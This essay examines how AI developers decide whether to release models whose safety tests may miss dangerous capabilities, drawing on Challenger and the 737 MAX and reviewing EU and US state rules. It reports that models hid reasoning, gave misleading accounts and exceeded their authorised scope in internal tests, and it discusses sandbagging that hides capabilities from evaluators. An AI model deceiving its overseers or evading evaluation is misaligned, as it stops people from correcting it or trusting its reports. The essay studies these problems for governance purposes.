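On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

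Feynman pointed out that if the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 25, and thought that special care might lower that to somewhat below 1 in 100. The shuttle programme lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

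Managers could point to 24 successful shuttle flights before the disaster, but that record was almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 on each flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed (0.99^24). Feynman noted that NASA officials repeatedly treated earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence that the damage was acceptable. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot does not make the next one safer.

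On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' original advice.

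The case shows that people in one organisation can hold estimates a thousand times apart without settling the difference, and that a supplier may soften a warning for a customer it depends on. An outside evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill is in a similar position to Thiokol. The analogy is weaker for the estimates themselves, because Feynman could check them against thousands of rocket flights, and evaluators have no comparable record of AI models with missed capabilities. The case also can't show how often managers are wrong to overrule a warning. Challenger is famous because the engineers were right, and investigators rarely study launches that went well despite similar objections.

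### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. In November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and Boeing began preparing a software fix.

The following month, the FAA completed a risk analysis that projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if nobody corrected the software (US House transportation committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, the same software activated on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

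The FAA's projection of 15 crashes covered a fleet expected to grow to nearly 5,000 aircraft over several decades, but fewer than 400 were in service in early 2019. If the risk is spread evenly and each aircraft flies for 30 years, the chance of a crash in the three months between the analysis and the second accident was only about 1%. The FAA may therefore have believed it could wait for the fix instead of grounding the aircraft at once. Either it was very unlucky or its analysis greatly understated the immediate danger.

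The officials acted on the problem rather than simply ignoring the number, but they chose a remedy that left the aircraft in service. A release board could make the same mistake by treating a residual probability of 3.7% as permission to launch now and improve the test later. A board considering this should ask how much harm could occur before the better test is ready, and what would happen if the estimate were several times too low.

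The 737 MAX case differs from an AI release in two ways. After the first crash, the FAA knew of a specific fault, while a board whose test found no dangerous capability knows only that the test may have missed one. Investigators also identified the common cause of the two crashes within days. If an AI model contributes to an attack, nobody may be able to establish that quickly, so other developers could continue to release models with the same undetected capability.

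### Testing under time pressure

Evidence from AI companies is more recent and much less complete than the records of these two disasters. In July 2026, Axios reported that some unnamed testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection with a usage limit, so they couldn't run large evaluations in the time available. McCaslin and colleagues described similarly short testing periods when they proposed their reporting standard in 2025.

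Chan said that short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all seemed to result from relying on companies' voluntary cooperation. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that external release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a model could already do damage during training or internal tests. On his view, even a long test just before release would come too late to prevent that damage.

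Short testing windows increase the chance of a miss. In the running example, if lack of time reduced the chance of adequate elicitation from 85% to 60%, the miss probability would rise from 31% to 51%. A team that reused the estimate from its original, longer plan would give the board a number that is too low.

The reports of cuts in testing time come from anonymous testers, who benefit if companies give them more access, and Axios did not identify the models or companies involved. A shorter period could also be adequate if testers had automated much of the work. The named evaluators' complaints are easier to check, but they are about the industry in general and don't show that any board knowingly accepted a worse test.

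### What staff told a reporter in November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models, they said, had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

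Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Employees at several companies felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. These accounts are the most direct recent evidence that staff expect decision-makers to disregard safety warnings.

In reply, an unnamed OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An unnamed Anthropic spokesperson said that a model can be unsafe even if the public never gets access to it, and that the company might delay its work or withhold a model at its own expense. The spokesperson also pointed to a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the article included no response from an executive to the specific claim about profits.

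Named people have voiced some of the concerns. Anthropic's alignment lead, for example, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But readers can't tell how representative the anonymous sources are, since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Those sources' fears were mainly about controlling models the companies already knew were powerful, not about capabilities that tests had missed. The article gives no example of an executive who received a miss probability and ignored it.

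### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, two months before that article appeared, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests.

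Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, which is a commercially valuable improvement. OpenAI withheld the model anyway, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevail. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and already had a new flagship to sell. Engadget reports that OpenAI also plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

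The decision followed failures that OpenAI had observed in its tests. Jain could name what the model had done wrong, and anyone who wanted to launch would have had to argue that the behaviour was acceptable. An executive who wants to delay a model whose tests found no failures has only an estimate of the chance that they missed one.

In August, OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra when it suspected, but had no proof, that the model had a dangerous capability. This is better evidence that a developer will act on uncertainty, but the suspicion was about one particular model. Neither decision shows whether a board would delay a model because its tests miss 31 in every 100 dangerous models, even though the model had passed them.

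## Rules and arrangements that make the estimate count

A board with reasons to disregard a 31% miss probability is more likely to heed it if its members face consequences for ignoring it, or if someone outside the company can see that they ignored it. A clear report alone won't persuade such a board. Several arrangements aim to create such consequences or outside scrutiny, and parts of them already exist in law.

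The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. None of these rules requires developers to state the chance that a pre-release test misses a dangerous capability.

### A limit fixed before the test

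Before testing starts, a board should set the highest miss probability it will accept, so that the result can't bias the choice. The limit also gives the evaluation team a strong argument for more time, because a test plan with a higher miss probability can't lead to a release.

The board can derive the limit from the release rule:

highest acceptable miss probability = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (loss ratio × prior odds)

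With a loss ratio of 40, a 10% false-alarm rate and prior odds of 1 to 9, the limit is about 20%. In the running example, testing now (31%) and testing for two more weeks (23%) both exceed it. Only the two-month plan with outside evaluators (12%) meets it. If the prior for the next generation is 50%, the limit drops to about 2%, so the board has to recalculate it for each new model.

The board must also decide whether the limit applies to the central estimate or to the top of the range. The two-month plan passes on its central estimate but fails at the top of its range (36%). A limit on the top of the range guards against optimistic estimates, but it also gives teams a reason to claim a narrower range than their evidence supports.

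Under the EU code, developers define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The tiers limit how capable a model may be before the developer must do more, but they don't limit how often a test may miss a dangerous capability.

### A written reason for going above the limit

Boards will sometimes have good grounds to release a model above the limit, for example to help defenders during an attack. Whoever makes that decision should sign a written explanation of why the release can't wait, what protection makes up for the weak test, and what finding would reverse the decision. Executives usually expect blame for a delay but little for a miss, and a signature makes it harder for them to escape blame for a miss.

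The EU code asks for much of this. Before a release, the developer writes a report for the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how the developer decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

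Executives can copy last year's reason for an exception into this year's form. A board should count the exceptions it grants, because a limit that it waives for four releases out of five does little to restrain anyone. Some executives will fear that a written reason could help a plaintiff, but Viscusi's mock jurors were no harsher on a company that explained its analysis than on one that had done no analysis.

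### Getting the estimate to the board

The senior officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know that engineers had originally advised against it. If evaluators report directly to the board, managers cannot soften or drop their warnings.

Under the EU code, a developer can meet its duty to assign responsibilities by giving oversight of these risks to a board committee or another independent body. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text before final passage) requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

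Quarterly reports to the board are too infrequent for a release decision. An evaluator who objects the day after one report may wait almost three months for the next, and the model could be on sale by then. The evaluation team therefore needs a fixed slot at the meeting that decides on the release. Even then, reporting directly to the board achieves little if the directors have the same interest in launching as the executives.

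### Protection for staff who report concerns

Evaluators who insist on reporting an unwelcome estimate may lose a promotion or their job. Legal protection reduces that risk. California's SB 53 protects staff who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The Illinois bill shows how whistleblower protection can fail to cover someone who reports a weak test. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" or that the developer has broken the law. An evaluator who knows that a model can help build a weapon clearly qualifies, but one who believes that a test misses 31 of every 100 dangerous models has not found a danger in this model. She might have to argue instead that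 the developer broke the law, for instance by misleading the public about the risk.

The bill also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a flaw in the test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The bill does not cover outside evaluators, because they are not employees. New York's amended law has no section on staff protection, although it leaves other legal rights in place. The EU code gives a ban on retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture and does not change duties under the EU's separate whistleblower directive.

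### Outside evaluators with guaranteed access and time

If a rule guarantees outside evaluators access, they no longer depend on the developer's goodwill and have less to fear from reporting a high chance that the test missed a dangerous capability.

Samwald and colleagues' code goes further here than the American laws do. The developer must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. It must give them adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code says at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas some testers told Axios they had been getting only days. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access for further study, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

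These guarantees have gaps. The 20 days are only an example of adequate time, so a developer could argue that its own case needs less. The developer also selects the evaluators. If it searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without outside evaluators, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It can also skip outside evaluation for a model that it considers as safe as an earlier one, so any mistake in the earlier verdict carries over to the new model.

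Illinois instead requires a yearly outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes the auditor's report. But the audit examines whether the developer complied with the law and how well its internal controls work, so a developer that follows its own policy could receive a clean audit even if its test misses 31% of dangerous models.

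### Publishing estimates against outcomes

A team that reports a flatteringly low risk usually faces no consequences later. If the company had to publish each estimate next to what people found after release, a habit of understating the risk would eventually become apparent.

Regulators could build on two provisions in the EU code. The first says that developers must consider the limits of their assessments when they set safety margins, and gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. To consider that accuracy, developers need a record of past estimates. The second says that developers must forecast when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could score these forecasts as the dates pass. This would check a company's judgement about progress, and therefore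 its priors, but not the sensitivity of its tests.

A company that publishes its record of missed capabilities has a new reason not to look for more, because each one it finds makes that record worse. Another organization should therefore do part of the search and decide what counts as a miss.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

A company can adopt or abandon all these arrangements voluntarily. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

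The headline and the new condition both give competition as the reason. That reason has some merit, since a pause prevents less harm if a rival soon releases a similar model. But a pledge with this exception is weakest when developers are most closely matched, which is also when boards are most tempted to cut testing short. If every developer made the same exception, only one with a clear lead would ever pause.

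Anthropic's later six-week training delay shows that it can still slow down without the pledge, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). On 29 September, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that is not enforceable in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

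In November, Business Standard reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies. This suggests that independent testing had not yet become the norm. It doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, because embedded evaluators would also work inside the companies. A pledge would be easier to check if it stated who the evaluators are, which models they may examine, how much time they get and what they may publish.

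### What the EU code asks of the evidence

The code is the most detailed of the current rules on how developers should test.

| Subject | What the code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Results that are accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test | Minimum number of trials |
| Under-elicitation | State-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and at least match what relevant attackers could do | How much ability the test may still leave hidden |
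| Safety margin | A margin that allows for later improvements, weak elicitation and failing safeguards | Size of the margin |
| Uncertainty | An explanation of uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model | Any standard range or format |
| Probability | An estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is | Whether to use numbers or words |

As the last row shows, the code requires developers to estimate the probability of harm but does not require a number. It lists "unlikely" as an acceptable estimate, although the experiments on verbal terms showed that readers can take that word to mean very different probabilities. The code also does not require an estimate of how often a test misses a dangerous capability, so a developer could comply fully without telling the AI Office that its test misses 31% of capable models.

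Developers might still report part of that figure, because the code lists large samples and statistical power among the ways to demonstrate rigour. A developer that reports its test's power discloses how often too few trials would cause a miss, but not how often unsuitable tasks or concealment would.

The safety margin comes closest to a limit on misses. In STREAM's invented example, better elicitation lifted a model over a 60% limit. The model's first score, 47.3%, would pass if the developer subtracted a margin of 10 points from that limit, but not if it subtracted 20. To choose sensibly between the two, the developer has to estimate how much of the model's ability its test fails to elicit, which is one of the main inputs to the miss probability. The AI Office could ask to see that estimate.

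Signing the code is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement published by the Future of Life Institute, but the duties in the AI Act are mandatory. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. They normally send the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market, but can take up to 15 business days longer if they send an interim version. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

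### What the state laws require

The American laws focus on disclosure. The table lists the main duties of large developers. The New York and Illinois texts define these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | What developers must provide | Who receives it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Public | 1 January 2026 |
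| | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Public | 1 January 2027 |
| | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | State emergency agency | 1 January 2027 |
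| | Safety framework | Public | 1 January 2028 |
| | Yearly outside audit | Public, state emergency agency and attorney general | 1 January 2028 |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit as the main requirement SB 315 adds beyond the other two laws.

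The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to report on each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the company's framework. The report need not give a probability or say how sensitive the tests were. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes California's framework and report as identical to New York's, so California has the same gap. The Illinois bill repeats the list and adds a requirement for a machine-readable format. Under all three, a developer could summarise its results as "our tests found no evidence of the capability".

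New York could close this gap most easily. Its new office may consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could probably ask for a miss probability by regulation, without a new law.

Penalties are modest. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost the developer $10 million, ten times the highest first penalty. A company that weighed only the penalty against the cost of delay would break its own framework and launch. Regulators must also learn of a violation before they can seek a penalty. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's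 suspicions. An outside audit, as in Illinois, would give regulators another source of information.

California has since passed two laws that support outside checks but don't require developers to get them. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these bodies may charge developers market rates but can't let payment depend on the result. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The two laws may produce better auditors, but a developer that expects an unfavourable assessment can avoid asking for one.

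### Would a mandatory number be gamed?

Suppose a regulator required teams to report a miss probability and forbade release if it was above 20%. Critics could object that every team would then report 19%, so the regulator would learn very little from the number. A team could easily do this, as the running example shows.

| Link | Honest estimate | Shaded estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | 0.90 | 0.94 |
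| No undetected concealment | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Adequate elicitation | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Enough trials | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Miss probability | 31% | just under 20% |

No link rises by more than five percentage points, and each shaded figure stays within the team's original range, so a reviewer could hardly call any of them dishonest. The objection therefore holds for a number that rests partly on judgement and that nobody checks.

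A calibration record, which compares a team's estimates with what later proved true, makes large distortions risky. Suppose a team claims to miss only 10% of models that just barely have the capability, but actually misses 31%. A regulator secretly includes 20 such models among those the team tests. If the claim were true, the team would detect about 18 of them, so the regulator could treat 15 or fewer detections as evidence against it. A team that really missed 10% would score that low about 4% of the time, while the check would expose this team's false claim about 79% of the time.

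Small distortions are much harder to catch. If the same team claims to miss 20%, a check of similar strictness would expose the false claim only about 26% of the time. Catching it 80% of the time would take roughly 90 planted models. A regulator could get that many by pooling results over several years, or across all the developers that use the same outside evaluator. Results should be recorded under the evaluator's name as well as the company's, so that a team known for understating its miss rate can't start with a clean record at its next client.

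Critics also worry that the duty would discourage honest estimates, since a company might fear that a truthful figure of 31% would be used against it in court. Existing laws reduce that fear slightly. New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly and reasonably estimated 31% would not breach the ban if the true figure proved to be 50%. But the exemption covers only that ban, so victims could still sue under other laws. In California, SB 813 also helps slightly by making an audit that follows a recognised standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in court.

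Lawmakers could offer more protection, but keeping the estimate out of court altogether would also hide evidence that a board had ignored it. A narrower rule could protect evaluators from claims over an honest estimate that proved wrong, and stop courts from increasing damages merely because a company had made an estimate. Plaintiffs could still challenge the decision to release the model. The company would qualify only if it had filed the estimate with an outside body before the test, so that nobody could write a convenient one afterwards.

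Teams are more tempted to understate the chance of a miss when the estimate decides whether they can launch. Under a 20% limit, a team whose estimate is 21% could launch only by lowering it. A rule that only requires teams to publish the estimate, its range and its basis has no such threshold. A regulator could start by requiring publication, plant models for a few years to check the estimates, and set a limit once it knew which teams' estimates to trust. Until it set the limit, a board could publish an estimate of 31% and still launch.
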